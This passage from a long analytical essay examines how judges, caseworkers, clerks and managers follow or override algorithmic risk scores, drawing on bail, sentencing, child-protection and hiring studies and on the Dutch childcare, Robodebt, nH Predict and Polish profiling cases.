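But Simon's account fits CarCorp about as well. The team tried one option at a time, started with cheap data and lowered its ambitions whenever something failed. This is satisficing, which doesn't require problems and solutions to be matched by chance. The two theories differ over whether a different order of events would have produced a different target. It probably would have, because the analysts' shortcut came at a convenient moment, but nobody can rerun the project to check.

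The healthcare algorithm predicted cost, as was standard across the industry. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit and government developers also used cost as a target. Convention and the interests of those who pay therefore explain the choice better than who attended a meeting in one firm, and neither theory is needed to explain it.

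Professional norms explain most of what happened in radiology. The same specialists read scans every day, they agreed on the aim, and regulatory guidelines required them to form their own judgement before seeing the tool's. These conditions are almost the opposite of an organised anarchy. One radiologist asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when the doctor was still responsible. In child protection, managers told staff how to use the tools, so hierarchy also played a part there, although the aims were less settled.

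Judging from these few cases, the garbage can model seems more useful for understanding how people build a tool than how trained professionals use it. The builders have different jobs and no shared standard, and often work together for a few months. The professionals who later use the tool have colleagues, rules and someone to answer to. They also receive a target that is already fixed, and may have no way of finding out how it was set.

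### When the tool is a language model

The tools in these studies produced a score, a flag or a mark on an image. With generative AI, a manager can skip most of the steps that CarCorp's team struggled through and ask which leads look good. The lack of data at least forced the team to say what it meant by quality. Without that pressure, the meaning of "good" may vary with each employee's prompt.

Evidence from real organisations is starting to appear, though much of it comes from experiments. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on new product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it.

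The experiment also found that, without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, much as Simon's executives saw their own departments' problems when they read the same business case. With AI, both groups' proposals were more balanced. This could help an organisation whose departments overlook each other's concerns. But the balance may have come from the model, in which case nobody at the company had decided how to weigh technical advantages against ease of sale.

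Researchers would need to observe staff for longer to find out whether they notice such choices and start to argue about them. Rajpurkar, who also co-founded a radiology AI company, told Radiology Today that the evidence on people's biases in using AI comes from fairly narrow tools, and that more general models might change the relationship completely. He has a commercial interest in the second claim being true, but he is right about the evidence.

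## Records from courts, child protection and hiring

Records cover far more decisions than fieldwork can, and they often include what happened afterwards. Economists have therefore used them to study how often people would have done better to follow the tool. The answer depends on what "better" means, and the records rarely include the decision-maker's goal.

### The case for following the algorithm

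In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends heavily on a prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' choices with those of a machine-learning algorithm.

In one simulation, using the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the number of people jailed. In another, it reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. If courts could really achieve gains this large, judges would need good reasons to override the algorithm.

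The main obstacle to testing this is selective labels: a decision determines whose outcomes the researcher can see. As *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, if a judge jails a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for his hearing. Suppose a judge jails a man with a clean record because he threatened a witness in the corridor. The file doesn't mention the threat, so the algorithm would release him. If researchers assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with equally clean records, they will overestimate how well the algorithm performs.

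Kleinberg and colleagues made use of two features of courts: cases are assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 commit a crime. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 100 do. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes they know, and use the algorithm to pick the 200 with the highest predicted risk to jail. If 90 of those 200 committed crimes, 60 offenders remain among the 700 still free, compared with 100 among the strict judge's 700.

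This comparison uses only known outcomes, so it can show that the strict judge picked the wrong extra people to jail, but not what would happen if the court released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed. It also assumes that the algorithm makes the decisions, whereas most courts give the score to a judge who can ignore it.

### When a decision only looks like a mistake

Kleinberg and colleagues also had to deal with omitted-payoff bias, which arises when a judge's decision looks wrong when measured only by the outcome the algorithm predicts, because the judge also had an aim that the researcher left out.

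The hotline's rule also works for bail. A judge jails a defendant when *pH* > *L*, where *p* is now the chance that he will commit a crime if released, *H* the weight she gives to that crime, and *L* the weight she gives to keeping this particular defendant out of jail. Suppose *H* is 100, and she sees a 20-year-old with a 40 per cent risk and a 45-year-old with a 25 per cent risk. Two very different judges could make the same decisions:

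| | 20-year-old | 45-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 40% | 25% |
| Judge who thinks youth lowers blame | Believes 40%, *L* = 44 | Believes 25%, *L* = 22 |
| Judge who misjudges the risk | Believes 15%, *L* = 22 | Believes 25%, *L* = 22 |
| Decision of both judges | Release | Jail |

A simulation would jail the 20-year-old instead of the 45-year-old and show a gain of 0.15 expected crimes prevented, with no extra use of jail. This is a real improvement for the second judge, but the first judge knew the risks and made the choice she wanted. The court file looks the same in both cases because it doesn't record what the judge believed or how she weighed her goals.

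Kleinberg and colleagues checked two other aims that judges might have, preventing violent crime and avoiding racial inequity, and the algorithm still did better. This makes the gains harder to dismiss, but the checks cover only aims that the researchers thought of and could measure. The simulations may have missed others, such as mercy towards the young.

### Virginia: youth raises the risk and lowers the blame

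In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what happened when Virginia gave judges a risk score for sentencing. The state had abolished parole and needed prison beds for violent offenders, so legislators set a goal of keeping 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses on their chance of another felony conviction within three years.

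The score added up points from a checklist. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult added nine. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the cover sheet of the judge's papers recommended "alternative punishment", such as probation or a shorter jail term. A judge could ignore the recommendation without giving a written reason, because the ordinary sentence still complied with the state's guidelines.

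Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Since the two groups were otherwise very similar, this is good evidence that the recommendation caused the differences. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44 per cent of the cases where it appeared.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the whole policy by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the score was introduced. Eligible defendants' chance of incarceration and average sentence hardly changed, and these estimates were precise. Judges had apparently become more lenient when they saw the recommendation and harsher when they didn't. The main estimate was that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, but Stevenson and Doleac conclude only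 that there was no robust evidence of a reduction in reoffending.

Age seems to be much of the explanation. If judges had always followed the recommendations, defendants under 23 would have become 15 points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points, so judges undid most of the effect. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to a long tradition in sentencing of treating young people as less to blame. Following the score would have meant treating youth as a reason for prison instead of leniency.

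This interpretation is persuasive because sentencing is meant to punish as well as prevent crime. But a judge who underestimated how often young people reoffend would also have been lenient with them. The cover sheet didn't correct such beliefs, since it showed no percentage, and even the full score only ranked defendants against each other.

The tool may also have been of little use. Stevenson and Doleac built their own version and found that, even under ideal conditions, its predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. They also found no evidence that prison had made high-risk people more likely to offend later, which would have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up.

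Some overrides favoured white defendants. In the courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Across the state, racial disparities did not detectably change, though the estimates could not rule out a 12 per cent relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. A consistent pattern shows that overrides aren't random, but the aim behind them may still be illegitimate.

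The log also missed some decisions. Only about 70 per cent of defendants who seemed eligible had a score on file. This was partly a problem with the data, but staff at the state's sentencing commission said courts were less likely to calculate a score when the prosecutor and defence had already agreed a sentence. Skipping the tool in this way has much the same effect as overriding it, but it can't be counted as an override because there was no recommendation.

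In the version published five years later, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) keep the main conclusion and describe the pattern of overrides as "suggestive of alternative objectives". Their simulations show that following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether the judges should have followed the score therefore depends on how Virginia weighs those two effects, which the state never told them.

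### A recommendation as cover

Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Yet after courts adopted it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24 per cent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac think judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score. Several judges had told them that releasing someone who then reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have reoffended.

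Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tests this idea more directly using bail decisions in Kentucky. From 2011 to 2013, the state classed defendants with scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. Defendants with 13 and 14 points were therefore in different bands, although their risks were presumably almost the same.

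Judges received recommendations in only some cases, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by a relative 30 to 40 per cent. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 40 of 100 such cases, they would be lenient in 52 to 56. A year earlier, Albright (2024) had estimated the increase at 50 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

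Her explanation is that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice. On this account, judges made many of their harsher decisions without a recommendation to protect themselves, not because they misjudged risk or were trying to serve the public in some other way. Omitted payoffs can include the decision-maker's own interests, so finding that an override served another aim doesn't justify it.

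Some judges may have changed their decisions because they learned from the recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants how the state wanted them to weigh liberty against crime, rather than because they had someone to blame. Albright says only that her results are consistent with her explanation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling judges the state's policy without putting a recommendation on each case, so that judges had guidance but less protection from blame.

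The fear of blame can also push judges towards harshness. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a 2024 study of bail, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The quick reversal suggests that the judges were responding to the election rather than to new information about risk.

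Kentucky's judges also did not all treat the advice in the same way. Slides from an earlier stage of Albright's work show that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. A recommendation that protects a judge from blame for leniency may help defendants only when the judge is willing to follow it.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

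In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that judges varied widely in how they used risk scores. A statewide average can therefore hide that some judges improve on the tool's decisions and others make them worse.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this for bail judges in one US city, using records that begin in October 2016. A judge may override the algorithm simply because they want to release more or fewer people than it recommends. To rule out this reason, the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

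Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm also released 80 and only 12 did so, the judge's overrides made the predictions worse. But if she had overridden the algorithm only by accepting a higher risk threshold, to release more people, both would have released the same 80, with the same results. At the hotline, this method would find no error in either manager's decisions, because both accept the same score and differ only in their thresholds of 5 and 20 per cent.

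Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to highly salient events, though the evidence is only suggestive. The article's page at the Review of Economic Studies, which has since accepted it, gives the same 90 per cent figure.

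This is the strongest evidence that many overrides are mistakes, but comparing judges with the algorithm at equal release rates does not rule out every other aim a judge might have. The merciful judge in the example released one of her two defendants, the same number as the algorithm would have, and still looks worse because she released the riskier one. Some of the 90 per cent may be judges like her. Overreacting to a recent shocking case is harder to explain as the pursuit of a different aim.

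Comparing defendants who are alike in everything a judge might care about except risk can help separate mistakes from preferences. If a judge is lenient towards the young, she should still release the safer 20-year-olds before the riskier ones. If she jails the safer ones instead, leniency towards youth can't explain the mistake. The economist Ashesh Rambachan used this kind of reasoning to study New York City's judges. According to The Jerusalem Post, he analysed 758,027 release decisions and found that the decisions of at least 32 per cent of judges were inconsistent with defendants' actual risk.

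That figure is a minimum, so it does not show that the other judges predict well. It also depends on which characteristics the researcher allows a judge to care about. If a judge is lenient with defendants who look after young children, and the data don't record children, her leniency may still look like an error.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

All of these studies depend on finding groups of cases that happen to be comparable. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a team led by Kosuke Imai instead randomly assigned whether the judge in each case received the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends how strict the judge should be.

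*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which reports preliminary data, found that the risk assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The results for subgroups are only suggestive. The assessment seemed to make the judge more lenient with women at every risk level and stricter with men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes. Racial differences did not change substantially.

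Similar decisions can still differ in accuracy, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024) also examined, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, whether the judge imposed cash bail on the right people. They count a decision as correct if the judge requires cash from someone who would otherwise have missed court or offended, or releases without cash someone who would have done neither.

Selective labels seem to make this impossible to measure, because nobody knows how defendants who had to pay would have behaved otherwise. Randomisation gets round the problem. In an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group, the judge makes these decisions:

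| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no trouble | 560 | 590 |
| Released without cash bail, missed court or offended | 140 | 150 |
| Cash bail required | 300 | 260 |

Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would have caused no trouble if released without cash bail. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge needlessly required cash from *N* − 560 people without the score and *N* − 590 with it. Whatever *N* is, the score prevented 30 needless demands for cash. It also led to ten more mistaken releases, so wrong decisions fell by 20, or 2 per cent of cases.

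Whether the score improved decisions still depends on the county's goal. If the county thinks one mistaken release is as bad as five needless demands for cash, the ten extra mistaken releases outweigh the 30 demands avoided, and the score has made decisions worse. A trial like this can measure how much the score changed the number of errors of each kind, but it can't determine how the county should weigh them.

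In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that the assessment alone would generally have done worse than the judge. So this judge's overrides seem to have helped, unlike those of most judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied.

The two findings may not conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while an algorithm in the Dane County comparison could perform worse by being too strict. The preliminary report concluded that the assessment's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless the county considers missed hearings and new crimes very harmful. The trial also tested only one points-based assessment in one county, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes one judge's decisions.

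The method could be more widely useful than the result. In a December commentary, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the central difficulty as evaluating a new system with data from the system it is meant to improve. An agency could also apply the method to a hotline by randomly withholding the score for a while, but it would first have to choose an outcome it could observe, such as a child's later hospital visits.

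### Wrong scores on a real hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs the hotline whose workers had told Kawakami and colleagues that the score measured something different from what they were trying to judge. The county's records cover a period when a technical fault caused the software to show some workers the wrong score, which accidentally created conditions similar to an experiment.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores shown to workers. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They were not simply ignoring the tool, because their behaviour had changed when the county introduced it.

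This is some of the best evidence that overrides can contain useful information, because a technical fault has nothing to do with how anyone ranks an agency's aims. The workers had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could probably tell that something didn't fit, though they may not have realised that the score itself was faulty. The result is much more reassuring than the cockpit experiment, where students followed most of the wrong instructions. But it doesn't show that workers would catch a fault that shifted every score in the same direction, since no single call would then stand out.

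In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 per cent when workers made the final decisions, and would have been 20 per cent if the algorithm alone had decided which calls to investigate.

Workers said they had considered each family's whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. They may have corrected errors in its predictions, or they may have accepted the predictions and given more weight to the burden of an investigation on Black families. Either could explain a smaller gap. The smaller gap doesn't show whether children were safer, and because the comparison is with the algorithm alone, it doesn't show whether installing the tool increased or reduced disparities.

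The agency helps decide whether children are removed from home, so to find out whether overrides protect children, researchers need an outcome that it doesn't help decide. Grimon and Mills used hospital records in a randomised trial at a different child-protection agency (*Better Together?*, 2025). Teams of workers saw an algorithm's score for some reports but not for others.

Children had substantially fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers saw the score for their report, and racial disparities in contact with the agency narrowed. Serious injuries are rare, so a few cases can change the injury estimate considerably. The workers' discussion notes suggested that having the score left them freer to concentrate on other details of the allegation. The improvements did not seem to come from following the score closely.

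If this is right, how often workers agree with the score would be a poor measure of the tool's value. The tool might be useful because it lets workers answer one question quickly, leaving them more time for the questions it can't help with. An agency that responded to low agreement by making overrides harder could lose that benefit.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring is a simpler case, at least when an employer says clearly what it wants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. High turnover was expensive for these firms, so they cared about how long people stayed. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

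After firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15 per cent longer. But among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's ranking hired people who left sooner. This suggests that the exceptions often came from bias or mistakes rather than from something managers had learned in an interview.

Managers who often overrule a test may also be worse to work for, which would make their staff leave sooner no matter whom they hired. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because green applicants whom managers first passed over and later hired tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had preferred.

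The managers might also have chosen people who would leave sooner but work harder. Some of the firms recorded output per hour, so Hoffman and colleagues could check this, and they found no sign that overrides led to more productive hires. They handled omitted-payoff bias well by naming another aim that might justify the overrides and measuring whether the overrides had served it.

Their check doesn't rule out other aims a manager may have had, such as hiring someone who could start on Monday or get on with a difficult team. But these employers had a clear interest in keeping staff and doing the work efficiently, so a manager who does worse on both needs a good explanation. A child-protection agency that hasn't ranked its aims can't put the burden of proof on its staff so easily.

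### Asking people what they believe

Outcomes show whether an override prevented harm, but not what the person was thinking. *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime* comes closer to showing a person's thinking. Researchers asked prosecutors how the chance of rearrest for a violent crime varied with a defendant's age and criminal history, then linked the answers to cases the same prosecutors had received almost at random.

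Prosecutors underestimated how much rearrest declines with age and overestimated how much it rises with a longer criminal record. Their beliefs also helped predict whom they incarcerated. This is direct evidence of mistakes, because a prosecutor who thinks a 45-year-old is nearly as likely to be rearrested as a 20-year-old is wrong about a fact, regardless of how lenient he wants to be.

The finding complicates the Virginia case. Anyone who underestimates the difference in risk between young and old will be too lenient with the young relative to the old, even if they don't think the young are less to blame. Prosecutors negotiated many of Virginia's sentences, so some of the leniency that seemed to reflect a traditional aim may have come from misjudging risk. We can't estimate how much from the survey, because it covered violent rearrest, while the Virginia score predicted any new felony conviction.

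The hotline agency could collect similar information at little cost. In a random tenth of its calls, it could ask the worker to estimate the risk before she sees the score, then record her decision and one sentence of explanation. It would have to compare those calls with the rest, because asking for an estimate might change what she does. Experiments have shown that seeing a score can change how much weight people give to risk, so the agency should ask for her estimate again after she sees it.

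Suppose she hears about the six-year-old's bruise, estimates the risk at 30 per cent, sees the tool's score of 12 and still sends an investigator. If she still estimates 30 per cent after seeing the score, she disagrees with it, and the agency can check over many such calls whether she or the tool predicts injuries better. If she now estimates 12 per cent, she has accepted the score but is applying a lower threshold than the vendor's 20 per cent. In that case, more training in how the tool works would not change her decision, and her managers would have to tell her which threshold they want.

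## Inquiries and law: who was supposed to be watching

The agency's records of overrides are useful only if somebody with the authority to act reads them. Inquiries, lawsuits and other records help to show whether anybody did in the four cases below, from the Netherlands, Australia, the United States and Poland. In the American case, the court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs are right.

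### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps parents pay for childcare so that they can work. It pays the allowance in advance and settles the correct amount later, which gets money to families quickly but leaves officials little time to check claims. In 2013, news broke that a gang had collected Dutch benefits for Bulgarians who didn't live in the country, and politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud. Officials then had to keep paying quickly while treating claims with more suspicion.

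The tax authority, which administers the allowance, used its own risk model to score claims, and staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory.

The reviewers were meant to be the safeguard because they could clear a family, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why a claim had scored highly. They also worked under an all-or-nothing rule. If a hypothetical family received €12,000 for the year and should have paid €1,000 of its own towards childcare, but could prove it had paid only €800, the authority would demand the whole €12,000 back instead of reducing the allowance in proportion.

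In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. That August, the National Ombudsman, who like Palmen could not order a change, called the authority's treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh.

*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials, blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government. Parliament had passed a strict law, which officials read as leaving no room for leniency, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Officials could therefore defend their decisions by citing the judges, who could in turn cite the law.

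The model's share of the damage is hard to establish, although people often blame the scandal on an algorithm. Officials investigated the 232 families in the ombudsman's report because of their childminding agency, not because of a risk score. A model that picked families at random would have exposed them to the same rule, but it would not have singled out people of foreign nationality.

### Robodebt

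Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. In many cases its system raised a debt without an official assessing it first, so it was more an automated decision-maker than a recommendation tool. The scheme is relevant here because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) documented the failure of supervision in detail.

Ministers wanted to protect the integrity of the welfare system and save money. They expected to save more than a billion Australian dollars. The Department of Human Services built an automated system and fed it income records from the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. The system divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

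Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system would assume that she had earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, so she would appear to have concealed A$13,000. She could correct the error by finding old payslips, but if she didn't, the department would treat the debt as real. Before the scheme, department staff had often asked employers for this information themselves, but now it was in effect up to the person accused to override the system.

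Many people raised concerns about the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Early in 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that reached Cabinet soon afterwards said that no new legislation was needed. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with the head of her department in early 2017. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so the scheme continued. In 2018, an outside law firm reached a similar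 view in a draft opinion, which the Department of Social Services never asked it to finalise.

The 2015 episode resembles a decision by flight in the garbage can model. The legal problem was attached to the proposal in February but was no longer attached when Cabinet decided, although nobody had solved it. The model explains this kind of separation by timing, whereas the Commission's account is mostly about people who had reasons to keep the problem from Cabinet.

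The prospect of a public ruling that no department could shelve finally led the government to concede a court case in November 2019 and stop raising debts from averaged income alone. By then it had unlawfully recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, according to the judge who approved a later settlement.

### Allegations and findings about nH Predict

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people, and Medicare Advantage lets them receive its benefits through a private insurer. If a patient needs a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital, the insurer decides whether to pay and for how long.

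A company called naviHealth manages this care for UnitedHealthcare's plans. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes naviHealth's goal as promoting appropriate care in the most appropriate setting at the appropriate time. It adds that Congress wanted private plans to help control Medicare's costs. Both aims can be sincere, but the word "appropriate" does not specify how much an extra week of nursing is worth.

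naviHealth also supplies the tool, nH Predict. It began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it the following year. The tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain and where similar patients went afterwards.

The company says people make all the decisions. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, review continuing stays. They can approve more care, but if they can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, and only the physicians can refuse payment. UnitedHealth Group maintains that the physicians do so without relying on nH Predict. This is one party's account, and the court has made no finding about it.

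Even if the account is correct, the tool may still influence the result. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay, although the company says the schedule is up to their clinical judgement. In a hypothetical case, the tool predicts a stay of 16 days, so the coordinator collects the patient's records on day 14 and refers her to a physician. If it had predicted 25 days, it might have been day 23 before anyone asked whether she should leave. The physician decides independently, but the tool has helped determine when there is a decision to make, or a "choice opportunity" in the garbage can model.

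The plaintiffs argue in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that customers paid premiums for a promised review of their claims and that the insurer used nH Predict instead. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, they also allege that staff had a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the tool's prediction and risked discipline if they missed it. If this is true, coordinators who were free to override the tool had a strong reason to follow it.

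The newsletter also explains the "90 per cent error rate" that people often attribute to nH Predict. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appeals succeeded but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If both figures apply to the same denials, fewer than two in every thousand were successfully appealed. The appeal figures don't show whether the other 998 were right or wrong, and patients with the strongest cases were presumably more likely to appeal.

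Federal investigators have better data, but it doesn't cover the tool. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed denials.

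Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. If every denial had gone to appeal, the share reversed would have been somewhere between

*as* and *as* + (1 − *a*),

depending on what would have happened to the denials that nobody challenged. With *a* = 0.18 and *s* = 0.95, the range runs from 17 to 99 per cent. So at least a sixth of the denials did not survive a second look, which is bad enough, but the appeals cannot show whether the true figure is nearer a fifth or nearly all.

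naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors, and insurers later reversed 97 per cent of its denials on appeal. The inspector's summary doesn't mention nH Predict. UnitedHealth says that coordinators had stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, a year before these data. If that is right, the tool can't have caused these denials, and something else about the way naviHealth works needs explaining.

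The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages from three insurers for a 2024 report by its majority staff. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for post-hospital care rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, according to *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*, Becker's Hospital Review's coverage of the report. But naviHealth and its tool had arrived together in July 2019, so investigators could not use the increase to separate the software's effect from that of the contractor, its staff or its instructions.

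In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge required UnitedHealthcare to name the members of its internal AI Review Board and hand over its documents about nH Predict. Until those documents become public, outsiders won't know what warnings the board received. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) opened its inquiry in May 2023 and wrote to UnitedHealthcare again in July 2026. It noted that naviHealth denied nursing-home residents admission to skilled nursing care more than three times as often as it denied other members. The inspector general recommended that the agency in charge of Medicare find out why so many initial denials are overturned on appeal, but the agency neither explicitly agreed nor disagreed.

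Only appeals can reverse a denial in this system, but each one corrects a single case and leaves the procedure unchanged. A patient who can't wait may go home or start paying out of pocket before the appeal is decided.

The trial may not settle much about the tool either. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. These depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court need not decide whether the patients should have received more care. It ordered the company to disclose how it designed nH Predict and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators, but not the tool's source code, data or rules.

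In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may slip. On 1 September, the court gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose other changes, and it issued a further scheduling order on 18 September. Georgetown Law's list of major filings includes no ruling on the merits up to that date.

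### Poland's 0.58 per cent

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The labour ministry wanted both to tailor help to each person and to spend limited money where it would do the most good. It supplied software that assigned each person a profile based on their answers in an interview with a clerk. The first profile was for people who needed little help, the second for those who needed training or similar support, and the third for those the software rated furthest from work. People in the third group could get very little of the usual help.

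Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. It links this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

The number of overrides may understate the clerks' influence, because they also entered the answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile could record an ambiguous answer differently, and this wouldn't count as an override. It also isn't clear what would make a profile mistaken. Whether a 55-year-old with a bad back belongs in the second or third group depends partly on how much the state is willing to spend on her.

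The authors and the country's human rights commissioner criticised the system, but neither could shut it down. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of it because a ministry regulation specified the data the system used, which only a statute could do. The government ended the profiling in 2019. As in Australia, the challenge succeeded on a question of legal authority, without anyone having to show that the profiles were wrong.

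### Who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little real control. The operator protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although confusing displays or automation had contributed to them.

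Contrary to what her idea predicts, the Dutch reviewers and the Australian compliance staff on the whole did not take the blame. The Dutch government resigned, and the Royal Commission directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials. The inquiries themselves may explain this, since investigators with access to memos can trace a decision up to the people who made it. Without an inquiry, the public might have known only the name of the clerk on the letter.

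While these schemes were running, the blame fell mainly on the people they were supposed to serve. Officials treated Dutch parents as fraudsters, and Australians had to disprove debts they didn't owe. The operators Elish describes were at the controls, but a parent who had lost a childcare receipt had less power over the system than any employee and still took most of the blame.

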